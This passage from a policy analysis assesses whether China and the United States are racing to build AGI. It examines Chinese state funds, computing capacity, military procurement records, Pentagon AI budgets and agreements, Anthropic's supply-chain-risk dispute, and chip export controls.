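|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central science budget | 398 billion yuan ($55 billion) | 2025 | A year's budget for all fields | Some, since AI is one priority among many |
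| Government guidance funds | 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.07 trillion) | Two decades to the end of 2024 | Commitments, which investors may not have paid in | Part of the quarter or so that goes to AI firms of all kinds |
| The chip industry's "Big Fund" | 687 billion yuan ($98 billion) | Three rounds, in 2014, 2019 and 2024 | The size of each round | Little directly, more through better chips |
| Bank of China's support for AI | 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) | Five years from 2025 | A target, mostly for finance that firms must repay | Some, for firms that can repay it |
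| Local compute vouchers | 1–10 million yuan per organisation | Each year | The most one user can claim | Very little |

The figure for the science budget comes from Meta-Guide, a website that also puts unclassified federal AI research in America at about $3.3 billion. The ratio of the Chinese figure to the American one is 17 to one, but this is even less meaningful than Wang's ratio because the Chinese budget also covers sciences unrelated to AI.

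Guidance funds have by far the largest headline figure, at 7.7 trillion yuan. Leia Wang, in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, takes it from the research firm Zero2IPO, which added up the registered capital of 2,178 funds. Without the funds that pay for infrastructure, commitments total 6.44 trillion yuan, only 62% of the announced target of 10.39 trillion. Neither total measures how much money companies have received.

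Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* summarises another estimate, from a 2024 working paper by Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They found that government venture funds had invested $912 billion, 23% of it in AI firms. The AI share would be about $210 billion, or $21 billion a year if it was all invested within the past decade. Their total is close to Zero2IPO's figure without infrastructure, $895 billion, although Zero2IPO's figure is for money committed rather than invested. The two totals may include much of the same capital at different stages.

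The term "AI firm" also covers many kinds of company. Leia Wang reports that Chinese start-ups in embodied intelligence, many of which make humanoid robots, raised about 50 billion yuan from all investors in the first nine months of 2025. She adds that roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies had closed or deregistered in two years. Only a handful of Chinese companies have ever tried to train a frontier model.

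The way public money reaches Chinese companies is awkward for AGI research, and a government that had decided to bet on AGI could have designed a better system. National managers usually pass capital to regional funds, which pass it to smaller funds that private investors often run. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they move, so they often require a company to bring business back to their area. Private investors protect themselves with redemption clauses, which oblige a company to buy back their shares if it misses a target such as a date for going public. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain such a clause, and in about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. As a result, even when a fund nominally invests for 15 or 20 years, the company is expected to produce a return in three to five.

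Two newer funds focus more on advanced technology. McKay reports in *Inside China's State-Backed $8.2 Billion AI Investment Strategy* that the industry and finance ministries quietly set up a 60 billion yuan fund for early-stage AI projects in January 2025. It covers areas from chips and data to robots and self-driving cars. Meta-Guide overstates its size tenfold, at 600 billion yuan.

The size of the other fund is also easy to overstate. Late in 2025 the state planning commission and the finance ministry launched a national venture capital fund of 100 billion yuan ($14 billion), which they hope will draw in a trillion yuan from regions and private investors. Chan told Congress about a "$138 billion" fund, but that figure is the trillion yuan they hope to attract. By mid-2026 the fund's three regional funds had signed more than 25 deals in chips, quantum technology, drugs, AI and other fields.

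The Big Fund looks much more like a national mission. It has backed Chinese firms at nearly every step of chipmaking, including the manufacturer SMIC, and its third and largest round came after ChatGPT appeared. Chan calls the wider effort "a Manhattan Project-like program", with Huawei coordinating a network of foundries and equipment makers. But the programme he describes aims to make chips without foreign help, and a government would have ample reason to fund that even if it had no interest in AGI.

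Bank lending is the easiest channel to overrate. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) lists the state-dominated banking system among four main sources of money for AI, but loans, unlike grants, have to be repaid. If Bank of China lent the entire trillion yuan at one percentage point below the market rate, the subsidy would be about 10 billion yuan a year, plus whatever borrowers failed to repay. A developer with no profits and an uncertain route to AGI is also a poor candidate for a loan.

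The vouchers are small. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, finds that they cover 10–30% of a typical purchase of computing time. A developer that claimed the full 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) could pay for almost none of a frontier training run with it. Some cities also offer the vouchers to users outside AI. MERICS also says that most Chinese developers of language models rely mainly on private funding.

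### Why the totals disagree

The IDA Science & Technology Policy Institute, a research centre that serves the US government, has a useful method for checking claims about Chinese AI spending. Its researchers ask where the money came from, who finally received it, how it got there and over what period. They also ask how much of it paid for things other than AI or research, and whether the funding worked as advertised. Few headline figures include all of this information.

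Double counting is a particular risk when money moves through several layers of funds. Suppose a national fund of 10 billion yuan puts everything into a regional fund, which raises another 20 billion. The regional fund then puts 10 billion into a local fund, which raises 10 billion more. The three funds' registered capital of 10, 30 and 20 billion yuan adds up to 60 billion, but outside investors supplied only 40 billion. Adding the amount in a central announcement to the amounts in the provincial announcements that follow it risks the same error.

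Published estimates of China's AI capital expenditure in 2025 differ by more than a factor of two, but government spending accounts for much of the difference. Bloomberg Intelligence put the figure below $40 billion, counting major cloud providers, which USCC lists in *Two Loops* as Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, SenseTime and Kingsoft Cloud. Bank of America put the total at 600–700 billion yuan, or $84–98 billion, according to Fintech News Hong Kong's *China’s AI Capex to Hit 700 Billion Yuan in 2025* (2025). That total included up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) from the government, Tech Wire Asia (2025) reported. Subtracting that $56 billion leaves $28–42 billion, which is consistent with Bloomberg's figure.

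In a third estimate, researchers led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University expected technology and telecoms companies to invest 490 billion yuan (nearly $70 billion) in AI in 2025, 58% more than the year before. They included ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is missing from Bloomberg's list, and the three big state-owned telecoms operators. Analysts might classify a data centre built by China Mobile as either company or public spending, so adding Zhang's total to Bank of America's government figure could count the same data centre twice.

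Exchange rates also complicate comparisons of Chinese and American spending. A yuan buys more in China than its market value in dollars buys in America, and the usual adjustment for this roughly doubles Chinese sums. That adjustment is reasonable for engineers' wages and construction but misleading for AI chips, which make up much of the cost of a data centre and are no cheaper in China.

Bank of America's figure for government spending, 400 billion yuan, is the best evidence in these accounts for treating China as a racing state. It is nearly 0.3% of China's 2025 output of about 140 trillion yuan, not far below the 0.4% at which Apollo and the Manhattan Project each peaked. By this measure the Chinese state may be committing a historically large share of its resources to AI, and it is certainly committing a larger share than Washington does through its civilian budgets. Chhabra (2025) had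 some basis for telling the Senate that Beijing was "mobilizing vast national resources" to catch up with America and overtake it. But the estimate covers data centres and equipment for every use of AI, whereas Apollo's money went toward one goal, so judging the purpose of the Chinese spending requires looking at who uses the machines.

### What the companies can afford

Alibaba, the largest private spender to have published a plan, said in 2025 that it would invest 380 billion yuan (more than $53 billion, according to Chan) in AI and cloud computing over three years, and later said it would spend more. Even $60 billion would average only $20 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Bloomberg Intelligence expected spending by Chinese cloud providers to stay flat in 2026. Others expected growth, which Goldman Sachs' *China’s AI Providers Expected to Invest $70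 Billion in Data Centers* (2025) connects partly with expansion overseas. A company that builds abroad to win customers is competing for a market, even if its chief executive talks about AGI.

The start-ups have much less money. MiniMax, a rival of Z.ai, raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, less than 1% of what Microsoft spent in 2025. Z.ai also sought money from the stock market, which a company would be unlikely to do if the state had chosen it to build AGI at any cost.

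The Big Fund was to lead DeepSeek's first round of outside investment, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes news and is not a strong source. If the deal went through on those terms, a state fund would own part of the company whose founder is most credibly devoted to AGI, which deserves more weight than another guidance fund's target. It would be good evidence of a race if the fund also gave DeepSeek priority access to scarce chips or set it a capabilities goal. A stake alone has an ordinary explanation, because the fund exists to build up Chinese chipmakers, and they benefit when a popular developer adapts its models to their products.

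MEXC also reports that investors with links to the Chinese government joined more than 140 AI deals in 2025, compared with about ten a year before 2018. The state is clearly investing in the industry, but it is spreading its money across many deals, whereas a Manhattan Project would fund far fewer recipients.

### China's share of computing power

The National Data Administration says that China had 1,882 exaflops of "intelligent computing capacity" at the end of March 2026. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. Chips can do rough calculations much faster than precise ones, so the total means little unless we know which kind the officials counted. We also can't tell from the total how much of the equipment is in use, or whether it could work together on one model.

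Spending gives a rough idea of China's share of the computing power added worldwide in 2025. If China's capital expenditure on AI that year was between $40 billion and $98 billion, and the four American companies spent $350 billion, China accounted for 10–22% of the combined spending. Its share of new computing power was probably near the low end of that range or below it, because other countries and other American companies were buying too. Chinese chips also cost more to make per unit of computing power, because foundries without the best lithography machines have to pattern each layer several times, which ruins more chips. Miller (2025) told the Senate that America and its partners would probably keep "a dramatic lead in computing power" for several years.

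The difference is even clearer in individual models. USCC estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, about 33 times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max (about 1.5 × 10²⁵). Of the 2025 models USCC listed for each country, these two used the most computing power in training.

China's supply of AI chips is growing quickly, however. Chinese chips took 41% of the domestic market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held 90% or more before 2023. Chan reports that Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips in 2026, and that Cambricon, a smaller maker, plans to make 500,000 of its own. An American chip is considerably more powerful than any of these, but a year's output of more than a million chips would be enough for a very large training project if the government put them in one place.

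### The national computing grid

Beijing has two large schemes for organising this computing power, and officials describe both as networks. Constantin (2026), in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*, reported in June that the government was drafting a five-year plan for data centres across the country, using 80% domestic technology. Nieuws.nl's *China bouwt landelijk netwerk van AI-datacenters* (2026), which follows Bloomberg's account, puts the cost at 2 trillion yuan. Government agencies were working on the plan with state companies to help Chinese AI firms and encourage the use of AI.

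The plan was a draft that unnamed people described to journalists, so it sits on the second rung of the ladder. Spread evenly over five years, 2 trillion yuan is 400 billion a year, the same as Bank of America's upper estimate of government spending in 2025. The plan might therefore only maintain current spending. The 80% rule would also slow progress. A government that wanted AGI as soon as possible would buy the best chips it could get, yet Beijing has restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 even after Washington agreed to allow its sale.

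Officials and engineers presented the other scheme, a national computing grid, at a conference in Shanghai in July. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) quotes Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory, on its three stages. The first is to pool the country's computing resources, meaning that the machines appear in a single database updated in real time. Gao said this was about 70% done. In the second stage, over about five years, selected companies will begin to share tasks among their computers. In the third, which could take "one or two decades", anyone will be able to send a job to the network without knowing where it runs, much as people use electricity.

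A grid of this kind does little for frontier training. Developers train a large model by splitting one calculation among thousands of chips that continually exchange results, so the chips work best in one building, or in a few with very fast connections. A network that finds spare capacity for many separate jobs suits a hospital or a small factory much better. The grid is also due to be finished in the 2040s, and nobody who expected AGI to decide the contest within a few years would plan for so late a date. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reported in September that construction was speeding up, which brings wider access sooner but doesn't change the grid's purpose.

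There was also contrary evidence at the same conference, where Sugon, a state-backed manufacturer, announced that it had finished a cluster of 100,000 Chinese AI chips. America's planned Solstice supercomputer would have the same number of chips, though Chinese chips are individually weaker. The cluster shows that China can concentrate computing power when it wants to. Giving one developer exclusive use of it for a year would be far better evidence of an AGI programme than its size is.

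### Does scattered computing power rule out a race?

Most of the computing capacity the Chinese state has built so far is scattered and poorly used. Leia Wang counts more than 500 data centre projects that Chinese investors and local governments proposed in 2023 and 2024. Many of the resulting facilities stood idle or ran at 20–30% of capacity, and developers have since scrapped more than 100 projects. USCC also reports low use in western regions where local governments had offered to cut power bills by up to half. The planning commission has told local governments to stop duplicating one another's projects and has made new ones harder to approve, but it has not moved the chips to a national laboratory.

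*China's Approach to AI* (Yu 2026) explains this pattern with an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". Provinces compete to attract firms, and firms compete with one another. This wastes a lot of money, but Leia Wang argues that it serves Beijing's purposes. A price war among model developers cut the cost of using their models by more than 90%, and use rose sharply. Investors lost money while the country got cheap AI, as had happened earlier with electric cars. A government can tolerate that kind of waste if its aim is adoption, but not if it is running a crash programme that is short of chips.

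Bayes' rule can show roughly how much this scattering of computing power should count against the idea that China is racing. Suppose that a racing state would leave its computing power this scattered 30% of the time, and that other states would do so 90% of the time. An observer who began with a 20% estimate that China is racing would then fall to about 8%. But perhaps Beijing wants to concentrate chips and local officials keep frustrating it. If a racing China would look this disorganised 70% of the time, the observer would fall only to about 16%. These inputs are again illustrative, and 70% seems too high, because the chip programme shows that Beijing can override local interests and organise companies around a goal when it cares enough.

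Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, thinks that people who look for one central project misunderstand the Chinese system. Under what the Party calls the "new national system", the state builds computing centres, pays for research and sets standards, and companies such as Alibaba turn breakthroughs into products. Wide use of AI earns political support and revenue, while frontier research opens a path to AGI as a "sovereign capability". Johnson is right that a government can pursue adoption and AGI together. This account makes it hard to believe that the Party is indifferent to AGI, but a government can care about AGI without devoting exceptional resources to reaching it first, and it could divide the work this way without hurrying.

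*Two Loops* gives a different reason to discount the shortage of centralised computing power: China may need less of it. In the first loop, a company publishes a model, other developers improve or adapt it, and the next company starts from their work. By the end of 2025, developers had published more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. In the second, factories and robots that use AI produce data that can't be collected from the internet, which engineers use to improve the models. USCC gives the example of a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection cut the equipment repair rate by 20% and saved more than a million yuan a year. A small model can do that job without the most advanced chips.

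This is a good argument that China could do well in the contest over adoption, but a much weaker one about AGI. A model that spots faulty parts is useful because it is narrow, and a million such models would not add up to one that can do most cognitive work. USCC does not claim they would. In its glossary, it treats China's term for general AI as different in meaning from AGI, with manufacturing productivity as one of the aims. The data advantage also has limits. Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, complained in the *People's Daily* that China's good data were "fragmented and scattered", and security rules prevent companies from sharing much of their data.

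The argument is stronger if AGI depends on experience of the physical world, as some of the Chinese scientists whom Hannas and Chang study believe. Chinese developers have also achieved a great deal with limited resources. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on an index of capabilities at a quarter of the price. That success came partly from advances in efficiency, which Brookings describes in detail, and probably partly from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

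Both methods help a country stay close behind, but distillation cannot take it past the model it copies. A more efficient technique helps whoever has the most chips once others learn it, and American companies can read the papers that Chinese developers publish. If the Chinese government wanted to reach advanced AI first, it would therefore still need to gather far more computing power than it has so far given any single developer. Huawei's and Cambricon's plans suggest that it will soon have more chips to allocate, and outsiders may be able to see where they go.

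## What the two militaries are buying

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, and a government that wanted to hide a push for AGI today might also put it in the defence budget. Military purchases are therefore worth checking separately from civilian spending. They often leave detailed records, because armies have to tell suppliers what they want.

### What procurement records can show

A request for proposals shows what a military wanted. An award notice also identifies the winner and often the price. Neither shows whether the product worked or whether soldiers used it.

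The records also omit classified purchases, which would include any secret AGI programme. A large published figure may be only the maximum a contract allows. Researchers have to decide which of many thousands of purchases count as AI, and CSET's *Tracking Industry in Government Contracts* describes this as challenging even with American data. A keyword search may miss a "software support" contract that involves AI and pick up an order for ordinary servers.

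CSET has counted the PLA's AI contracts for the same eight months twice, with very different results. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) drew on more than 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020. It identified 343 AI-related contracts from April to November, about 1.9% of the PLA's public contracts in that period. CSET later compared the American and Chinese militaries over the same months, looking for seven uses of AI, such as autonomous vehicles and automatic target recognition, and found only 119 Chinese contracts. The USCC cited this lower count in 2024 and gave a total of almost 2,000 contracts, which makes the AI share about 6%. The second count is about a third of the first, but the share is about three times as high. Both may be reasonable answers to slightly different questions, but a reader who saw only one would think the number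 was much more certain than it is.

### What the PLA bought in 2023 and 2024

The best recent evidence on the PLA comes from award notices. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, analysed 2,857 AI-related notices published between January 2023 and December 2024. They searched for notices containing any of several hundred Chinese terms. They then checked the project titles against a longer list of terms, and separately used GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, to assess whether each purchase met their definition of AI. A person decided the cases where the two methods disagreed.

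Their broad definition covers any purchase that "may involve" developing or using AI, hardware that could support it, and the collection or processing of data, but excludes medical systems. The terms for titles include "data", "software" and "server", so the 2,857 notices probably include some ordinary computing.

However, a broad search helps in looking for signs of AGI. McFaul and colleagues included "strong AI", "general intelligence", "model training" and "distributed training" in their lists. They did not include 通用人工智能, the term for AGI in China's five-year plan, but their first search would have found it because it contains the Chinese for "artificial intelligence", which was on the list.

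The sums are small. The 2,090 notices that listed a price total $535.5 million over two years, an average of about $256,000 each. If the other 767 contracts cost the same on average, the total would be about $730 million, or $365 million a year. Alibaba's investment plan averages more than 50 times that a year. In 2021 CSET estimated that the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the US military. That estimate covered all of the PLA's AI spending, while McFaul and colleagues added up only the prices listed in the notices, so the lower figure for 2023 and 2024 does not mean that the PLA cut back.

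The PLA also spread its contracts across at least 1,560 organisations. State-owned defence companies won the largest, averaging about $747,000, and the electronics group CETC alone won 90. Among repeat winners, firms reporting no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions, but theirs averaged only $170,000. The purchases included simulators for drone pilots, speech translation software, and a model for reorganising swarms of underwater drones mid-mission. A CETC research institute received $5.1 million for a system to gather and use large amounts of data. Training a frontier model would require spending far more than that on a single project.

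The PLA's purchases are growing, but at an ordinary pace. There were 1,249 notices from May to December 2024, up from 1,039 in the same months of 2023. That is a 20% increase, although McFaul and colleagues report 16%. The value of the contracts rose by only 12.5%, to $183.2 million.

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined an earlier step, what the PLA had asked for. They collected more than 9,000 requests from the same two years, identified AI by much the same method, and concentrated on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. Most of the requests had small budgets, and companies often had only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA was experimenting with many ideas and didn't expect all of them to work.

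Many of the PLA's requests were for help in finding things. It wanted software to recognise submarines from sonar recordings, track ships by combining data from several kinds of sensor, and work out the orbits of satellites. It also wanted systems to predict political unrest from news and social media, and tools for making and detecting deepfakes. For one security system, it asked for more than 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses.

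Some requests did involve advanced models. The PLA asked contractors to install models from DeepSeek, and it sought chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD. In another request, it wanted to combine large general models with specialised ones to analyse video, speech, text and code together. But in these cases the PLA wanted to use models that companies had already trained. Probasco and colleagues describe no request to train a frontier model and do not mention AGI.

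### How much the missing AGI contract matters

Probasco and colleagues also found no requests for major weapons systems in the public notices. The PLA buys warships and missiles, so it must arrange its biggest purchases elsewhere. A crash programme to build AGI would probably be missing from the notices for the same reason.

A smaller effort could also be missing from the notices. The PLA can download DeepSeek's models for free, so its engineers could adapt them without signing a contract. The PLA published many of its requests to attract companies that had never worked for the military, but Beijing wouldn't need to advertise if it had already chosen a developer to build AGI.

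On the other hand, the PLA was surprisingly open about some sensitive subjects, including offensive cyber operations and tracking satellites that it might want to attack. An organisation that careless might have left some trace of a large AGI programme, such as an order for training data. If 85% of racing states and 99% of other states would leave no trace in the public notices, an observer who started with a 20% estimate that China was racing would lower it to about 18%. These inputs are illustrative, but the estimate will change little as long as a racing state would probably keep its programme out of the notices.

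Orders for chips would be more informative, because a military training its own frontier model would need many thousands of them. Probasco and colleagues left most requests for chips to a later study. Their records also end in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, so they cannot show whether R1 changed the PLA's plans.

Probasco and colleagues' work is now difficult to check. The requests are no longer online, and the team does not cite individual documents because the material is sensitive. Other researchers cannot easily look for an AGI project that the team might have missed, and anyone who studies the PLA's purchases from 2025 or 2026 may have fewer documents to examine.

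### Pentagon budgets and the $200 million agreements

The size of the Pentagon's AI budget depends heavily on what counts as AI. According to Transformer, the department's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. For fiscal 2026, the department listed autonomy separately in its budget for the first time and requested $13.4 billion for it.

That does not mean spending on AI rose sevenfold in two years, because about $9.4 billion of the 2026 request was for uncrewed and remotely operated aircraft. Much of a drone's cost is in its airframe, engine and sensors, and a person may still fly it remotely. The autonomy heading can also leave out AI spending, since software that helps a fighter's radar pick out targets may be in the fighter's budget. Anyone comparing fiscal 2026 with fiscal 2027 would first have to check what the headings cover, because moving an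 existing drone programme under "autonomy" would look like growth.

The gap between announced and committed money is even wider in the Pentagon's agreements with frontier developers. In July 2025 it announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, a month after OpenAI received one of the same size. The four ceilings add up to $800 million, but the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 when it signed the OpenAI agreement, or about 1% of the ceiling, according to its award notice. If the other three agreements began in the same way, the government had committed about $8 million in all.

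| Sum | What it is | Share of Berg and Ho's $122 billion benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| $13.4 billion | Request for autonomy, fiscal 2026 | 11% |
| $1.8 billion | Request for AI, 2024 | 1.5% |
| $800 million | Combined ceilings of the four agreements | 0.7% |
| $2 million | Money obligated to OpenAI at signing | 0.002% |

Later orders would add to the $2 million, but the Pentagon is unlikely ever to reach the combined ceiling because its agreement with Anthropic ended in a public fight over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance (Lee, 2026). Other large figures need the same caution. Transformer says that Palantir has won "up to" $10 billion in Pentagon contracts, which is also a ceiling.

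In its agreement with OpenAI, the Pentagon asked for prototypes that would help with combat and office work, and did not ask the company to train a more capable model. Even if the four developers had received the full $800 million, it would have been only about 0.1% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend on AI in 2026. The Pentagon is a prestigious customer, but its money doesn't determine how fast these developers reach AGI.

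### The Pentagon's hurry

The strongest evidence that the Pentagon is racing comes from what Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has said and done about speed. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes his AI strategy memo of January 2026, where he wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what people intend, so he sounds very much like someone racing to AGI.

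But Hegseth was mostly trying to get soldiers and officials to use AI sooner. He wanted companies' newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. A government that expected to win by building AGI first would be unlikely to measure its speed from that date. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* describes plans to give the whole department access to models such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and to turn intelligence about foreign equipment into new weapons faster. When Hegseth told senators in the spring that "we absolutely have to stay ahead", his examples were targeting and battlefield awareness.

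Hegseth's push for speed has still put pressure on safeguards. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he promised a "wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress". He counted testing and evaluation among the possible barriers, and set up a team with the power to waive some requirements. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. The posts may be empty for ordinary reasons, such as trouble with hiring. But a race to adopt AI can weaken safeguards even if nobody in it is trying to build AGI.

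In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office", in line with the administration's new name for all AI. According to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), the office's mission and existing programmes did not change.

### The AGI steering committee

Congress has told the Pentagon to think about AGI, in the usual sense of the term. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the relevant part of the annual defence act, which became law in December 2025. Congress gave the defence secretary until 1 April 2026 to set up the steering committee. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, are to lead it. Its other members include the deputy heads of the armed services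 and the department's chief financial officer, so it would have enough authority to change plans and budgets.

The committee must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems that "approach or achieve" AGI. It must also forecast which technologies might lead to AGI. Congress listed frontier models, AI agents, brain-inspired chips and ideas from cognitive science. That range would partly address Hannas and Chang's complaint that Americans watch only language models. The committee must also assess what adversaries may do with AI, including "any pursuit or development" of AGI.

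These duties do not require the Pentagon to build AGI. As Lawfare points out, Congress did not define AGI, so the committee could decide that almost any advanced system qualifies, or that none does. A government that thinks AGI may be coming could assign these duties to prepare for it, whether or not it was racing. The word "any" also suggests that Congress was not sure China was pursuing AGI.

Basumallik and colleagues found no public document showing that the Pentagon had met the April deadline, or that the committee had held its first meeting, by 30 June 2026. The Pentagon did not have to announce either, so the committee may have been working without public notice. But Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and required it to meet only once every three months. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its senior members will delegate the work and that the committee will become a formality.

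Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks wanted the committee to identify the most influential people in Chinese AI, examine China's security practices and investigate how someone might sabotage a frontier model. He also asked for a briefing within 60 days on the Pentagon's plans.

The committee's report is due by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part, which could give outsiders a rare official account of what the US military thinks China is doing about AGI. The report should also cover the money, people and infrastructure the Pentagon needs for advanced AI. A request for a huge supply of computing power to train the Pentagon's own general model would be much better evidence that the United States is racing than the committee's existence.

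### Why Washington penalised a leading developer

In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, although it would presumably need the company in a race. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law behind such designations is meant for cases where an adversary might sabotage or subvert a military system.

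The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In April a federal court refused to lift the label, according to a news report cited in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. In August a court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

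This looks like strong evidence against an American race to AGI. The designation deprived the military of some of the best models available, threatened Anthropic's revenue, and distracted its executives with a court case. Anthropic's conditions concerned what the military could do with Claude and would not have slowed the development of the next model. A government that cared only about reaching AGI first could have accepted the conditions, or bought from another company and left Anthropic alone.

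However, a racing government might care more about controlling its suppliers than about speed. If officials expect AI to decide wars, they will not want a company to be able to veto its use during one. This worry is more serious with AI than with most weapons, because an AI developer can train a model to refuse certain tasks and may keep changing it through updates, while the maker of a tank has little say over it after delivery. Officials will mind this more if they expect models to become more powerful. General Groves similarly put control ahead of speed in the Manhattan Project when he restricted what scientists at different sites could tell one another, although some of them complained that this slowed the work.

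The government also had other suppliers, which limited how much speed it gave up. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with leading AI companies to use their systems on classified networks. In June President Trump ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to make sure they could quickly adopt the most advanced models "from multiple vendors", as Basumallik and colleagues report. Anthropic could also keep training models for its other customers. A government can punish one leading developer much more easily when several others are close behind than when only one company is near AGI.

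So the designation is only modest evidence against a race, and it isn't good evidence for one either, because a military with no interest in AGI would also object to a supplier's veto. The California court's finding of retaliation suggests that officials may also have had a more political motive, in which case the episode shows little about their AI strategy. If they had believed they needed Anthropic to win a race, they could have tried to compel it to work for them, but the Pentagon chose to do without the company. The USCC had already suggested using the Pentagon's power to make suppliers fill its orders first. Forcing Anthropic to reserve its chips and researchers for a government model would have been a costly step that fits a race to AGI much better than it fits ordinary military purchasing.

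### Military advantage without AGI

The two militaries are clearly competing over AI. CSET compared 300 American contracts with the 119 Chinese ones for 2020 and found that both sides were giving similar attention to similar uses, especially autonomous vehicles and intelligence. That was two years before ChatGPT. Since then the PLA has concentrated on tools that would weaken particular American advantages, above all in submarines and satellites. Its interest in detecting American submarines is better evidence of a contest than speeches about leading the world in AI.

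But this competition has a different goal from a race to AGI. It has no finish line, since an advantage in finding submarines may last only until the other navy builds quieter ones. Success also depends on things a more general model would not automatically provide, such as good sensors, secure communications and officers who know when to distrust a machine. The PLA is particularly interested in software that helps commanders make decisions, partly because it lacks confidence in its officers' judgement.

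Probasco and colleagues warn that American companies' lead in frontier models does not guarantee that the US military will use AI better than the PLA. Existing systems are powerful enough that how well a military uses them matters. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI-enabled Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran that began in February 2026.

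The two contests overlap most in cyber operations, where a better general model can also be a better weapon. If generals believed that the most capable model would let them disable an enemy's networks, they would have a military reason to want it first, and competition over today's tools could turn into a race to AGI. They would then need to do more than buy what companies sell, for example by paying for a frontier training run. CSET's researchers report nothing like this in the PLA's notices for 2023 and 2024, and the Pentagon's four agreements were for applications of models that the companies were already building for other customers.

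## Chip export controls and how both governments used them

Training a frontier model, whether for military or civilian use, takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. A government's decisions about who may buy these chips are good evidence of what it wants, because each decision means giving something up. American companies lose revenue when Washington blocks a sale, and Chinese developers lose computing power when Beijing blocks a purchase. Economists infer what people value from what they give up to get it, and call this revealed preference.

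For much of 2026, Washington was approving chip sales that Beijing was blocking. We would not expect the US to sell China the chips to build AGI if it believed AGI would arrive soon and be decisive, or China to refuse them if it were racing at full speed.

### Why chips limit training

The computing that goes into a training run is

number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed put to use × time.

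A developer with weaker chips can compensate by using more of them. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the analyst Chris McGuire argues that total computing power is the key factor and that this substitution works up to a point. Past that point, the extra chips need too much electricity and spend too long waiting for one another's results.

The two chips at the centre of the dispute are Nvidia's H200 and H20. By Nvidia's published figures, an H200 does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, about seven times as many as an H20. Training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. Running at 40% of their published speed, 200,000 H200s could repeat that training in about ten weeks, while 200,000 H20s would need about sixteen months. The H20's strength is its fast memory, which suits it to inference, which means running models that are already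 trained.

### From the first controls to the H20

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export licensing agency, restricted China's access to advanced chips and the computers that contain them. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts that the same rule covered chipmaking equipment and items for supercomputers.

In The Cairo Review, Triolo traces the controls to AI safety researchers' proposals to govern AI through its hardware and to officials' interest in "choke point" technologies that America could withhold. Around 2021 and 2022, he writes, a general worry about misuse became a worry about China in particular, including the possibility that it might reach AGI first. If he is right, fear of losing a race to AGI helped produce the controls before ChatGPT existed.

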